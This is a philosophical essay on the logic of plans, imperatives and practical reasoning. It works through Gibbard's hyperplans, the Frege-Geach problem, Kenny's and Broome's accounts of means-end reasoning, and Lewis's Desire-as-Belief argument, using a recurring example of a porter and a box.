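*Thinking How to Live* (Gibbard 2003) builds a logic for sentences that express something like the attitude Bratman described. Allan Gibbard is an expressivist, so he explains what an "ought" sentence means by describing the state of mind it expresses. *Modeling with Hyperplans* (Yalcin 2022) describes this method as asking what it is to think that Holmes ought to pack, instead of asking what the world is like when Holmes ought to pack.

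Philosophers often represent what a person believes by a set of possible worlds, namely all the complete ways the world might be that his beliefs leave open. Gibbard adds complete plans, which he calls hyperplans. A hyperplan *h* covers every situation that anyone could ever face. For each situation *w*, it picks out at least one of the available options as permitted, and we can write *h*(*w*) for the permitted ones. The content of a thought is then a set of pairs ⟨*w*, *h*⟩. (Strictly, each *w* is a world with a particular person and time marked in it, so that it fixes who is choosing and when.)

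Suppose the porter thinks that Box 7 is full. In every pair he leaves open, *w* is a world where it is full, and the plans make no difference. Now suppose he thinks that moving Box 7 is the thing to do. In every pair he leaves open, he moves it in all the options in *h*(*w*). Both members of the pair matter here, because a hyperplan permits options only relative to a situation. Yalcin points out that nobody can think that packing is the thing to do unless he also thinks that he is able to pack, and whether he is able to is a question of fact.

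If the porter leaves open only worlds where Box 7 is full, and the box is actually empty, he is wrong because he has ruled out the actual world. His plans can't be wrong in that way, because there is no actual hyperplan. Gibbard still allows ought-judgements to be true. In his reply to Yalcin and other critics, he treats truth as a thin notion, so calling it true that the box is to be moved is agreeing that it is to be moved. He now avoids calling such a truth a fact.

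One content entails another if every pair in the first is also in the second. The same definition applies whether the contents are about boxes, what to do, or both.

### Box 7 in four pairs

Suppose Box 7 is sealed, so the porter can't tell whether it is full or empty. Gibbard requires a plan to permit the same options in situations the agent can't tell apart. If the only options are moving the box and leaving it, and we set aside plans that permit both, there are two plans and two worlds, which make four pairs. The foreman, who has looked inside, tells the porter, "Either Box 7 is empty or it is to be moved."

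| | Plan: move Box 7 | Plan: leave Box 7 |
|---|---|---|
| World: Box 7 is empty | open | open |
| World: Box 7 is full | open | excluded |

"Box 7 is empty" would leave open the two pairs in the top row, and "Box 7 is to be moved" would leave open the two in the left-hand column. Both sets lie inside the foreman's set of three, so each sentence entails what he said. If the porter learns that the box is full, he strikes the top row from the foreman's set. That leaves only the pair in which the box is full and the plan is to move it, so he can conclude that it is to be moved.

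The foreman's sentence can't be split into a pure belief and a pure plan. A pure belief excludes whole rows, and a pure plan excludes whole columns. To exclude the bottom right-hand pair, the porter would have to believe that the box isn't full or plan not to leave it whether it is full or empty, and the foreman said neither. Together, a pure belief and a pure plan can leave four, two, one or no pairs open, but the foreman's sentence leaves three.

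So two unconnected lists, one of facts and one of things to do, are not enough. A porter with only these lists could not record what the foreman told him until he found out which half of it was true.

The porter could write "If Box 7 is full, move it" on the list of things to do, but this connects the lists, because he has to check the facts to see whether the entry applies. He may also need to reason from what he is to do to how things are. If the foreman adds, "It's not to be moved," the porter can conclude that Box 7 is empty. This would be a bad inference if he had decided to leave the box because he was tired. Logic shows only that he can't accept the foreman's first instruction while also holding that the box is full and is to be left. To know which of the three to give up, he has to remember where each came from.

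Yalcin asks why Gibbard uses one set of pairs rather than separate sets of worlds and plans. Suppose the porter thinks he ought to clear the store room because an inspector may come, and then learns that she has cancelled. He now thinks he needn't clear it, though he seems to have learned a fact without changing his standards. Gibbard's model has trouble with this because learning a fact only removes pairs, and if every pair required him to clear the room, every remaining pair still does. Yalcin therefore suggests hyperplans that take the agent's whole body of information as input, so that the same plans can give a different result when the information changes.

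Gibbard replies that what a person thinks he ought to do later depends on what he expects to know later, so surprising news can change that judgement too. He grants that two sets could represent Holmes's judgement that he himself ought to pack now. But they couldn't represent Watson's judgement that Holmes ought to pack, which depends on which plans Watson pairs with which situations. The two sets are connected even on Yalcin's proposal, since every plan takes the agent's information as its input.

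### Judging, deciding and picking

In 2003 Gibbard wrote that anyone who really thinks he ought to defy a bully right now will defy him if he can. The depressed porter looks like a counterexample. Gibbard answers that such a person is not of one mind, because the part of him that kept him from acting never accepted the plan. Yalcin is willing to treat this as a harmless idealisation, like the assumption in many models of belief that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs. But if the only sign that the porter's mind is divided is that he stays in his chair, Gibbard has protected the link between judgement and action by definition, as McDowell's defenders risk doing. We would also still need one set of pairs for the part of the porter that judges and another for the part that controls his actions to describe him accurately.

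Yalcin puts more weight on the opposite case, in which someone decides to do something without thinking that he ought to do it. He decides to walk to his couch and to start with his left foot, although he thinks the right foot would do just as well. Gibbard had said that a donkey between two equally good bales of hay can take one without rejecting the other, because it chooses from indifference. Yalcin accepts this but says that a single set of pairs still can't record both his view that either foot is permissible and his decision to use the left.

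Gibbard replies that by "planning" he meant deciding which options to permit oneself, not picking one of them. He later gave up the word because it needed so many disclaimers. He now says that to believe a person ought to do something is to require it of oneself, for the hypothetical case of being in exactly that person's position.

Gibbard's notion of a plan differs somewhat from Bratman's, whose argument for a distinct state of intention relied on people who settle on one of two equally attractive options. If a porter thinks noon and one o'clock are both acceptable and picks one o'clock, his plan in Gibbard's sense still permits either time, while his plan in Bratman's sense commits him to one o'clock. An agent that has to keep appointments needs to store both which times are acceptable and which one it has chosen.

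### What "wrong" means inside "if"

Expressivists face an objection that Peter Geach and John Searle raised in the early 1960s, and which philosophers call the Frege-Geach problem. It concerns arguments such as this:

1. If leaving Box 7 is wrong, then getting the driver to leave it is wrong.
2. Leaving Box 7 is wrong.
3. So getting the driver to leave it is wrong.

Someone who asserts line 2 disapproves of leaving the box, or plans not to leave it. But someone can assert line 1 while thinking that leaving it is not wrong. If the meaning of "wrong" is the attitude a speaker expresses by using it, the word seems to mean one thing in line 2 and something else after "if" in line 1. The argument would then equivocate, like one that uses "bank" in two senses.

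Schroeder (2008), in *How expressivists can and should solve their problem with negation*, credits Hare with the standard reply. "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green" have different truth conditions, but "green" means the same thing in both. Expressivists can likewise say that "wrong" means the same thing in every sentence, provided they have a rule for deriving the mental state a sentence expresses from the meanings of its parts.

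Gibbard's pairs provide such a rule. "Leaving Box 7 is wrong" always stands for the set of pairs in which the plan forbids leaving it in that situation. The "if" sentence excludes only pairs in which leaving the box is forbidden and getting the driver to leave it is not. Someone can therefore accept line 1 without ruling out pairs in which leaving the box is permitted. Any pair that fits both line 1 and line 2 also fits line 3, so the argument is valid.

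The sets are only bookkeeping unless something in the porter's mind corresponds to them. Schroeter and Schroeter, in *Is Gibbard a Realist?*, trace Gibbard's logic to consistency in planning. A man who hasn't decided whether to court a woman is free to go either way, but once he decides to court her, he commits himself to having no intentions that conflict with doing so. Morton, in *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment*, describes how Gibbard extends this idea to hyperstates. A hyperstate is a consistent way of completing a person's state of mind so that he has a belief about every question of fact and a plan for every contingency. The porter is committed to a claim if it holds in all of his hyperstates. If he accepts lines 1 and 2, he is committed to line 3 even if he has never thought about the driver.

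Set inclusion doesn't get rid of Ross's paradox. If a plan permits only options in which the letter is posted, it permits only options in which the letter is posted or burned, so "The letter is to be posted" still entails "The letter is to be posted or burned." Anyone who wants to avoid that result needs something like Fine's test as well.

### The trouble with "not"

Explaining why "Leaving Box 7 is wrong" and "Leaving Box 7 is not wrong" are inconsistent ought to be the easiest part of the Frege-Geach problem, but it has turned out to be hard. The argument about the driver depends on it too, because expressivists who call that argument valid have to explain why accepting its premises is inconsistent with denying its conclusion. Unwin (2001), in *Norms and Negation*, raised the difficulty against Gibbard's logic, and Schroeder made it the centre of the debate. We can put "not" into "The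 porter thinks that leaving Box 7 is wrong" in three places:

- The porter does *not* think that leaving Box 7 is wrong. (He may never have considered it.)
- The porter thinks that leaving Box 7 is *not* wrong. (He thinks he may leave it.)
- The porter thinks that *not* leaving Box 7 is wrong. (He thinks he must leave it.)

If thinking something wrong is disapproving of it, the original sentence becomes "The porter disapproves of leaving Box 7." "Not" can be added to this in only two places, giving "The porter does not disapprove of leaving Box 7" and "The porter disapproves of not leaving Box 7." Neither means that the porter thinks he may leave it.

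Schroeder proves that thinking that the porter may leave the box can't be disapproving of something else, if we assume that attitudes of disapproval clash when their objects are incompatible. Suppose "Leaving Box 7 is not wrong" expresses disapproval of some act *x*. To clash with disapproval of leaving the box, *x* must be incompatible with leaving it. In the same way, "Not leaving Box 7 is not wrong" must express disapproval of some act *y* that is incompatible with not leaving it. So *x* can happen only if the porter moves the box and *y* only if he leaves it, which makes *x* and *y* incompatible. Disapproving of both would then be inconsistent, but the porter can consistently think that neither leaving the box nor moving it is wrong.

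Expressivists have therefore added a second attitude, tolerance, and said that thinking an act is not wrong is tolerating it. They then have to explain why it is inconsistent to tolerate and disapprove of the same act, since states of mind can differ without being inconsistent. In Mabrito's illustration of a contrast drawn by Gibbard, Marie has a headache and Angela doesn't, so they differ but don't disagree. Schroeder finds a clear pattern in belief, where it is inconsistent to hold the same attitude towards incompatible contents, and intention seems to follow the same pattern. (If intentions had to be consistent only because they involve beliefs, expressivists could not use intention as a model, so they have a stake in Bratman's example of the forgetful cyclist.) But tolerance and disapproval are different attitudes towards the same content, so the pattern doesn't cover them.

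Gibbard answers that "not" takes the complement of a set, so "Leaving Box 7 is not wrong" stands for every pair that "Leaving Box 7 is wrong" excludes. This makes the two contents inconsistent, but Schroeder objects that it only describes the state of mind we were looking for, without explaining what that state is like or why it conflicts with disapproval. He compares this to a speaker who believes that permissibility and impermissibility are two unrelated properties and says that nothing can have both. She may be right, but treating the properties as unrelated leaves her no way to explain why.

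Schroeder also objects that Gibbard's complete planners are never neutral, so that for them thinking an act is not wrong is the same as thinking it is required. To fix this, James Dreier proposed letting the planners be indifferent between options. But the definition Yalcin quotes from Gibbard's book allows a hyperplan to permit several options at once. If we bring back the plans that permit both moving Box 7 and leaving it, they belong in the set for "Leaving it is not wrong" but not in the set for "Not leaving it is wrong." The sets then draw the right distinction, so the missing explanation is the more serious problem.

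Gibbard's reply of 2022 begins to explain why permitting and forbidding the same act conflict. He describes both by their roles in deciding how to act, where a person rules out some options and then picks from those he has permitted. A porter who both permitted and forbade leaving the box would have to keep that option among those he was about to pick from and also rule it out. This is a real conflict, and it doesn't depend on truth. It is less obvious why two people conflict when they judge differently what a stranger ought to have done a century ago, since neither of them will ever have to pick.

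Schroeder's own solution gives the attitude more structure. To think that leaving the box is wrong is to be *for* blaming people for leaving it, and to think it not wrong is to be for *not* blaming them. This structure has a place for every "not", and the two states are inconsistent in the familiar way, as one attitude towards incompatible contents. But Schroeder says that success with purely normative sentences doesn't show that the method works for a language that also contains descriptive ones. The porter needs such a language to understand "Either Box 7 is empty or it is to be moved." When Schroeder extended the method in his book *Being For* (2008), he had to treat ordinary belief as a way of being for something too. Gibbard's pairs handle the mixed sentence easily, but they leave the conflict between the attitudes largely unexplained.

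### Portner's To-Do List

The linguist Paul Portner uses a similar division to explain conversation. When the foreman says "Box 7 is full" and nobody objects, the proposition that Box 7 is full joins the common ground. When he says "Move Box 7", he adds the property of moving Box 7, rather than a proposition, to the porter's To-Do List. The porter is to make that property true of himself. The participants in the conversation then regard him as acting rationally to the extent that he does the things on his list.

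The list explains without further assumptions why nobody answers an order with "That's false" or "That's true", since a property by itself is neither true nor false. On Kaufmann's analysis the order means "You must move Box 7", so she has to add presuppositions that rule out using it as a report. She also has to explain why accepting a statement about what ranks best should guide what the porter does, whereas guiding his actions is the list's function. But the list is part of the conversation, not of the porter's mind. If he resigned that morning, he may let the foreman's order stand unchallenged and then go home without moving the box.

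The inference about Box 7 follows directly from Kaufmann's analysis. The To-Do List contains only "Leave no box in the store room", so Portner has to add a rule for combining it with the common ground. The natural rule is to rank the situations the porter could bring about by how well they satisfy his list. But Kaufmann uses this kind of ranking to interpret "must", so "You must move Box 7" is true relative to the list whether or not the order itself has a "must" meaning.

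Conditional orders are harder for Portner's account to handle. Charlow's *Restricting and embedding imperatives* finds that the To-Do List works well for plain imperatives but has trouble with ones like "If the temperature drops, shut the window!" For Kaufmann, "if" limits the situations we rank to those in which the temperature drops, just as it does with "must". She designed her account for such sentences, but Charlow thinks it doesn't handle either kind of imperative. Suppose the foreman says, "If Box 7 is full, move it." This might put "move Box 7 or have it be empty" on the porter's list, but then he can comply by tipping the contents onto the floor. It might instead put "move Box 7" on the list only once everyone knows that the box is full, but then he has to remember the order until that point, and neither the common ground nor the To-Do List has a place for it.

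## Whether reasoning from ends to means follows different rules

A porter who accepts an order to clear the store room still has to work out how. If the rules for working that out differ from the rules for reasoning about facts, that would support the claim that directives have their own logic, or at least that an agent has to handle them differently from beliefs.

### The practical syllogism and the locked door

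Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a practical syllogism, and some of the earliest examples are Aristotle's. In *On the Movement of Animals*, a man reasons that he needs a covering and a cloak is a covering, so he needs a cloak. He then starts making one. Aristotle said the conclusion of such reasoning is an action. *The Practicality of Practical Inference* (Small, 2022) quotes Anscombe's complaint that philosophers commonly take practical reasoning to be ordinary reasoning that happens to end in "I ought to do such-and-such".

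By ordinary standards the man's reasoning is invalid, because a blanket is also a covering. Poincaré's essay gives a stricter pattern: do A; you can't do A without doing B; so do B. Hansen's example is a command to open a door. You can't open it without unlocking it first, so you infer the command to unlock it.

Poincaré's pattern runs into trouble when the only means to an end is a crime. In a counterexample that Hansen bases on the work of Philippa Foot, a son has orders to support his aged parents and can do so only by robbing somebody. By the pattern, he should conclude "Rob somebody!" We could require the second premise to say that the means is the only *legal* one, which would be false of robbery. But Poincaré wanted science to supply that premise, and Hansen objects that science can't establish what is legal. A defender of the pattern might say that the inference is valid and gives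 the son a good reason to question his orders, just as people question their beliefs when they find that those beliefs imply something absurd.

### Necessary and sufficient means

The logics of satisfaction that grew out of Dubislav's device allow inferences from an end to its necessary means. With them, the porter can infer that he must get Box 7 out of the store room, but not that he should use the lift, because he could also take the stairs. But most practical thinking is about choices like the one between the lift and the stairs.

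Anthony Kenny's article "Practical Inference" (1966) reversed the direction of inference. As Hansen explains it, Kenny starts with a set of wishes and considers fiats, which are impersonal commands such as "Let there be light." A fiat is *satisfactory* if satisfying it guarantees that every wish in the set comes true. Fiat B follows from fiat A if B is satisfactory whenever A is.

This reverses the direction of ordinary entailment. Let *A* and *B* describe what two fiats call for. If *B* entails *A*, then *B* guarantees everything that *A* guarantees, so "Do *B*" follows from "Do *A*". If *B* doesn't entail *A*, then "Do *A*" is satisfactory for someone whose only wish is *A* but "Do *B*" isn't, so "Do *B*" doesn't follow.

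| | Logic of satisfaction | Kenny's logic of satisfactoriness |
|---|---|---|
| "Do *B*" follows from "Do *A*" if | *A* entails *B* | *B* entails *A* |
| Leads from an end to | a necessary means | a sufficient means |
| What follows from "Leave no box in the store room" | "Do not leave Box 7 there" | "Burn down the store room" |

Burning down the store room would leave no box in it. But suppose the porter also wants the building to be standing tomorrow. If we add this wish to the premises, burning it down no longer satisfies them all, so the conclusion no longer follows. In ordinary logic, by contrast, adding a premise never makes a valid argument invalid.

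Kenny didn't regard this as a defect. Rules for reasoning about facts should never lead us from truth to falsehood, and considering more facts doesn't make a true statement false. Practical reasoning should never take us from a plan that satisfies our wishes to one that doesn't, but a plan that satisfies some wishes can frustrate others, so we may have to reject it when we consider more of them. The porter, for example, would put the warehouse at risk if he couldn't withdraw his conclusion when he remembered that he wanted the building.

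Kenny's conclusions are also weaker than orders. "Burn down the store room" and "Carry every box into the yard" both follow from the foreman's order, although the porter can't do both. This isn't a contradiction if each conclusion only describes a plan that would work. This also weakens Hansen's objection that Kenny's logic lets us infer "Open the door and wear a tie today" from "Open the door". The conclusion would be absurd as a new order, but as a plan for getting the door open it would work, with one unnecessary step. Kenny's logic has no way to leave out that step, or to choose between plans that would all work.

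An agent can't use both rules freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives an argument of this kind about reasons, which it credits to Ryan Millsap. Applied to commands, it goes like this:

1. Clear the store room.
2. So, clear the store room or paint the van. (Nobody can do the first without satisfying this.)
3. So, paint the van. (This is sufficient for line 2.)

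We could replace painting the van with any other action. The step to line 2 has the form of Ross's paradox, and the step to line 3 is Kenny's. To avoid this result, the porter has to test each plan against the original order, not against something he derived from it.

To apply Kenny's rule, the porter needs only the ordinary belief that if he burns down the store room, no box will be left in it. Aune, in *Formal Logic and Practical Reasoning*, holds that the deductive part of practical reasoning needs no special logical principles, and could accept everything in the table. On Aune's view, Kenny would have described the direction in which people search for plans. This seems right, but like the Humean account of obeying an order, it doesn't explain how someone gets from believing that a plan would work to intending to carry it out.

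### Broome on intending the means

John Broome's account of reasoning addresses how people cross this gap. In *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, he describes someone who intends to attend a conference, believes he won't attend unless he registers in advance, and so comes to intend to register. On Broome's account, reasoning is applying a rule to *marked contents*, which are contents labelled with the kind of attitude the person has towards them. The person starts with ⟨I shall attend; intention⟩ and ⟨I shall not attend unless I register; belief⟩, and derives ⟨I shall register; intention⟩.

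Broome once thought that logical relations between the contents were enough to make such reasoning correct. He argued in *Instrumental reasoning* that reasoning about means is correct if its content is a valid derivation, just as with beliefs. Fink (2013), in *What is (Correct) Practical Reasoning?*, also explains correct reasoning about means by logical relations between contents. Broome (2015), in *Replies*, calls his earlier view "a bad mistake" and gives this counterexample:

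- I shall visit Venice.
- If I visit Venice, I shall be importuned by people selling handbags.
- So I shall be importuned by people selling handbags.

If all three lines express beliefs, the reasoning is good. But a traveller who *intends* to visit Venice shouldn't therefore intend to be importuned. The contents are the same in both cases, so they can't alone determine whether the reasoning is good.

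Broome therefore requires two stronger beliefs. The person must believe that the end implies the means, so that if he didn't register, he would fail to attend *because of that*. The handbag sellers example fails this test, since avoiding the sellers wouldn't keep the traveller out of Venice. He must also believe that the means is up to him. Someone whose secretary handles all his registrations may know that he won't attend unless he registers, but he need not intend to register.

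Given these beliefs, Broome says, rationality requires a person who intends the end to intend the means, at least once he believes the means depends on his intending it now. But someone who intends to attend and doesn't intend to register could also satisfy this requirement by ceasing to believe that he needs to register. Broome says it would be absurd to count this as correct reasoning. He therefore distinguishes what rationality requires from which attitudes it permits us to base on others. We may base an intention to register on the intention to attend and the two beliefs, but we may not base a change in our beliefs about registration on not intending to register. He admits that he has little explanation of why rationality permits some of these steps and not others, except for steps that lead to beliefs.

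### Deriving the rule from rules for belief

Bratman doubts that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. If it does, the rule about means might follow from the rules for belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view cognitivism. Suppose the porter intends to clear the room, knows that he will do so only if he intends to use the lift, and doesn't intend to use the lift. According to cognitivists, he believes that he will clear the room, so he should also believe that he intends to use the lift. On their view, he goes wrong because his beliefs don't fit together.

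But people can be mistaken about what they intend. In an example that Broome adapts from Bratman, someone who shops every Friday learns in July that the shops will be closed on the last Friday in August, and decides to go on Thursday that week. In early August he temporarily forgets this decision and believes he will go on Friday as usual. He still intends to go on Thursday, and will remember in time. He could fail to intend a means necessary for the Thursday trip without having inconsistent beliefs.

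The encyclopedia describes another problem, for a version of cognitivism on which nobody can intend to do something while believing that he won't do it. The porter has excellent evidence that he doesn't intend to use the lift, and he knows that he won't clear the room unless he intends to use it. By the rules for belief, he should conclude that he won't clear the room, and so give up his plan. But he could just as well decide to use the lift, a more obvious solution that he misses if he treats his own intentions only as evidence about what will happen.

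### Whether intending something creates a reason for it

We can read Broome's requirement in two ways. On the narrow reading, if you intend the end and have the relevant beliefs, rationality requires you to intend the means. On the wide reading, rationality prohibits the combination of intending the end, having those beliefs and not intending the means.

The encyclopedia's example is a man who intends to stay in power and believes he can do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the narrow reading, rationality requires him to intend the killing. If we ought to do what rationality requires, he has acquired an obligation to intend it just by being ambitious. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. Way points out more generally, in *Instrumental Rationality*, that we ought not to take wicked or crazy means. On the wide reading, the man can comply by giving up his ambition, and Foot's son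 by giving up his plan to support his parents.

The encyclopedia's supplement, *Problems for Wide-Scoping*, considers the case where the man can't change his ambition or his beliefs. Then he can avoid the forbidden combination only by intending the killing. If he ought to avoid the combination, and ought to do whatever this takes, he ought to intend the killing after all. But this argument applies Poincaré's pattern to "ought", and we have other grounds for doubting the pattern. Professor Procrastinate, an example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, ought to review a book and must accept the commission to do so. If he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review. Many people think he shouldn't accept, even though accepting is a necessary means to what he ought to do.

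Another objection is that the wide reading treats every way of avoiding the combination alike, although dropping a belief about the means because it is inconvenient seems less rational than taking the means or giving up the end. Broome's rule about what we may base on what is an answer to this objection, because it forbids us to drop the belief for that reason.

A better way to avoid bootstrapping may be to deny that coherence gives us reasons. In *Instrumental reasoning*, Broome argues that correct reasoning leads to a state that our other states rationally require, but that requiring a state isn't the same as giving a reason for it. The ambitious man would be more coherent if he intended the killing, but he would have no more reason to kill. On this point, reasoning about facts follows the same rules as reasoning about means. Someone who believes on a whim that Box 7 contains gold, and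 also believes that gold is heavy, would be incoherent if he denied that the box's contents were heavy, but the whim doesn't give him a good reason to think they are.

### Comparing means by expected utility

A decision theorist would say that the porter needs no inference from ends to means, because he can compare the expected utilities of the things he could do. Suppose a clear store room is worth 10 to him:

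| Option | Credence that the room will be clear | Expected benefit | Cost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the boxes down the stairs | 0.9 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Use the lift | 0.8 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Burn down the store room | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | −990 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The porter uses the lift. It isn't a necessary means, because he could use the stairs, or a sufficient one, because it may break down, so he would not have reached this choice by either logic. If he then hears that the lift has already broken down twice today, his credence that it will work might fall to 0.5. The lift's expected utility then falls to 5 − 1 = 4, and he takes the stairs. The extra information overturns his conclusion, as Kenny thought it should, but the porter has only updated a credence and repeated the calculation. The table also shows that burning down the store room is a bad choice because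 the loss would be too great. Foot's son can reject robbery on the same grounds, and Professor Procrastinate can turn down the commission because the review is so unlikely to appear.

This is the best account of how to choose among means, but it doesn't answer Broome's question. The calculation shows that using the lift has the highest expected utility, and the porter could believe this without getting up. Giving him a further desire to do whatever has the highest expected utility wouldn't help, because he might not act on that desire either.

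The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this problem to a Lewis Carroll story in which a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but not its conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the others are true then so is the conclusion, but the tortoise still refuses, and adding more premises never helps. Similarly, someone who doesn't take the means to his ends won't start doing so just because he acquires the end of taking them. At some point he has to be disposed to act on what he wants and believes.

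### Harman on entailment and changing one's mind

The tortoise's problem was with beliefs, so people who reason only about facts need a similar disposition. Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, argues that this disposition isn't a rule of logic. In logic, *p* and "if *p* then *q*" together imply *q*, but it doesn't follow that someone who believes the first two should come to believe *q*. If *q* is absurd, he should probably give up one of the others. If *q* is trivial, he has no reason to fill his memory with it. Even inconsistency is sometimes tolerable, since a person may find that his beliefs conflict and have no time to work out which to drop.

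Harman's point weakens Kenny's contrast between practical and theoretical reasoning. New information often undermines conclusions people draw about the facts, even though an extra premise can't invalidate an entailment between propositions. So practical reasoning isn't the only kind whose conclusions may have to be withdrawn.

The logic of imperatives also loses some importance. Even if "Rob somebody" follows from the son's orders, he doesn't have to accept it, any more than he has to believe every consequence of his beliefs. The porter also shouldn't store a separate command for every box that the foreman's order covers. Gibbard's pairs of worlds and plans have the same limitation, because they show what a person is committed to but not what he should think next. Aune says that ordinary logic is enough for the deductive part of practical reasoning, but that part leaves out most of what the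 porter does when he decides.

Decision theory also has a problem as a description of how people think. Harman says that finite creatures can seldom reason with probabilities, because the memory and computation required can grow exponentially. This fits the planning view best, since Bratman's case for intentions started from the fact that people have limited time and attention.

Harman's argument doesn't remove the difference in Broome's Venice example, because that difference is between two ways of reasoning, not between reasoning and entailment. A traveller who expects to visit Venice should also expect to meet the handbag sellers, but one who plans to visit needn't plan to meet them. A decision theorist can say that deciding to go raises the traveller's credence that he will meet them but doesn't make him like the prospect any better.

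## Whether wanting something can consist in believing it good

Decision theory could use credences alone if a desire were a degree of belief. The porter's desire to have Box 7 out of the store room would then be his belief that having it out would be good, and the surer he was, the more he would want it. David Lewis expressed this idea as an equation and argued that rational agents could not keep satisfying it as they learned new things.

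### Lewis's equation

Lewis was a Humean. In *Desire as belief II* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1996), he took Hume to mean that belief is the slave of desire, so that our actions serve our values according to our credences. He wanted to test the opposing view that some beliefs about what is good function as desires, much as besires would.

Let C be a person's credence function, V his desirability function on a scale from 0 to 1, and *A*° (pronounced "*A* halo") the proposition that *A* is good. The Desire-as-Belief thesis is that for every proposition *A*,

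V(*A*) = C(*A*°)

If the porter's credence is 0.7 that it would be good for Box 7 to leave the store room today, then its leaving has desirability 0.7 for him. In this simple version, a thing is either good or not, so the 0.7 measures how sure he is that the move would be good, not how good it would be.

The thesis is only about rational agents. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, credit Ruth Weintraub with the point that if the thesis were about everyone, it could be refuted without a proof, because people often fail to want what they believe to be good. So the depressed porter isn't a counterexample if his depression has made him less than rational.

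But once we restrict the thesis this way, it is no longer clearly anti-Humean. Smith, a Humean, allowed that rationality might require certain beliefs and desires to go together. Someone who thinks value depends on desire could also accept the equation, by reading *A*° as "*A* would satisfy my considered desires". Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, lists Weintraub and Daskal among the many critics who deny that the thesis is a plausible form of anti-Humeanism and think that better forms escape the proof. These critics concede Lewis's case against the equation, so they need another account of how desires are connected to beliefs about the good.

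The equation matters even to people who don't think beliefs can motivate. Graham Oddie suggested that an ideal agent would keep his desires in harmony with his beliefs about what is good. If Lewis is right, an agent who achieved this harmony in the way the equation describes would lose it, or stop being rational, as soon as he learned certain things.

### The proof

Lewis's proof of 1988 was algebraic, and he later called it needlessly complicated. The shorter proof of 1996 goes as follows:

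1. Suppose that V(*A*) = C(*A*°) in every rational state of mind.
2. Learning that *A* is true doesn't change the desirability of *A*. In Jeffrey's formula, V(*A*) is an average weighted by credences conditional on *A*, and conditionalising on *A* leaves those credences as they were.
3. Learning *A* changes the person's credence in *A*° from C(*A*°) to C(*A*° | *A*).
4. By line 1, his credence in *A*° equals the desirability of *A* both before and after he learns *A*. By line 2, that desirability hasn't changed. So C(*A*° | *A*) = C(*A*°), which means that *A* and *A*° are probabilistically independent.
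5. Since line 1 covers every rational state of mind, *A* and *A*° must stay independent whatever else he learns.
6. But if he learns that at least one of *A* and *A*° is true, they stop being independent, except in trivial cases.

Suppose the porter has credence 1/2 that Box 7 will leave the store room today and credence 1/2 that its leaving would be good, and the two propositions are independent. The four combinations of true and false are then equally likely. He then learns that at least one of the propositions is true, so he rules out the case in which both are false and gives each of the other three credence 1/3.

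| Case | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| The box leaves, and its leaving is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The box leaves, and its leaving is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The box stays, and its leaving would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The box stays, and its leaving would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

His credence that it would be good for the box to leave was 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 and is now 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. His credence that this is good *given that the box leaves* was (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2 and is still (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2. By the thesis, the desirability of the box's leaving has risen to 2/3. But if he then watched it leave, his credence that this was good would drop to 1/2, and the desirability would have to drop too, contrary to line 2.

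The problem also arises if he doesn't watch the box leave. The box stays in the case he ruled out, and Jeffrey's formula averages only over cases in which it leaves. The desirability of its leaving is therefore still 1/2, although his credence that its leaving would be good is now 2/3.

People seldom learn that at least one of two such propositions is true, but more ordinary evidence has the same effect. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, use the example of learning that *A* and *A*° are not both true. Suppose a colleague convinces the porter that boxes never leave this room when it would be good for them to. The porter rules out the top row of the table, which leaves three cases with a credence of 1/3 each. His credence that it would be good for Box 7 to leave is now 1/3, but his credence that this is good, given that it leaves, is 0. So news that it had left would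 have no value for him, though he still thinks it might be good for it to leave.

Weakening the equation to a near-equality doesn't help. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that the two sides can differ greatly, and that either can be the larger. Suppose the porter's credence in each of the two independent propositions were 0.1 instead of 1/2. Learning that at least one was true would raise his credence that the move would be good from 0.1 to 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, but his credence that it would be good given that the box leaves would still be 0.1.

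### Limiting what the porter can learn

The proof assumes that a rational person could learn any proposition and nothing else. Williams finds this doubtful, because it isn't obvious that we can learn a purely factual proposition without changing any of our views about what is good. Even if people always learn by conditionalising, there may be propositions that nobody could rationally conditionalise on.

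Bradley and List describe one set of limits that would be enough. They treat each possible world as a pair of a factual state and an evaluative state, much as Gibbard pairs worlds with plans. They assume that a person's credences about facts are independent of his credences about values and that he learns only facts. He therefore can't learn that at least one of *A* and *A*° is true, since this is partly about value. If *A* is purely factual and *A*° purely evaluative, they remain independent whatever he learns, and the thesis is consistent with line 2.

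These limits are severe. Whether it would be good for Box 7 to leave usually depends on further facts, such as what is in it, so *A*° is purely evaluative only when *A* describes what might happen in great detail. Bradley and List think the least objectionable version of the thesis covers only complete descriptions of the facts. The porter also couldn't learn anything about value from other people. If the foreman calls an outcome good, that is a fact about the foreman, and on these assumptions learning a fact never changes the porter's credences about values.

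Without these limits, *A* can be evidence about whether *A* is good. Bradley and List think we should then expect learning *A* to change how much someone values it, so they would keep the thesis and give up line 2.

### Believing it good if it happens

The porter's desire and belief came apart because the desirability of *A* depends only on what happens if *A* is true, while his credence in *A*° also depends on cases in which *A* is false. Huw Price proposed removing this difference in *Defending desire-as-belief* (Price 1989). As Campbell states it, Price's equation is

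V(*A*) = C(*A*° | *A*)

In the table, both sides are 1/2 before and after the update. When the cynical colleague convinces the porter, both fall to 0. Learning *A* can't make them differ either, because conditionalising twice on the same proposition has the same result as conditionalising once.

On Price's view, a desire is a conditional credence, which depends on two ordinary credences, rather than a degree of belief in a single proposition. This seems a minor concession, because an agent that stored only credences could still work out its desires from them.

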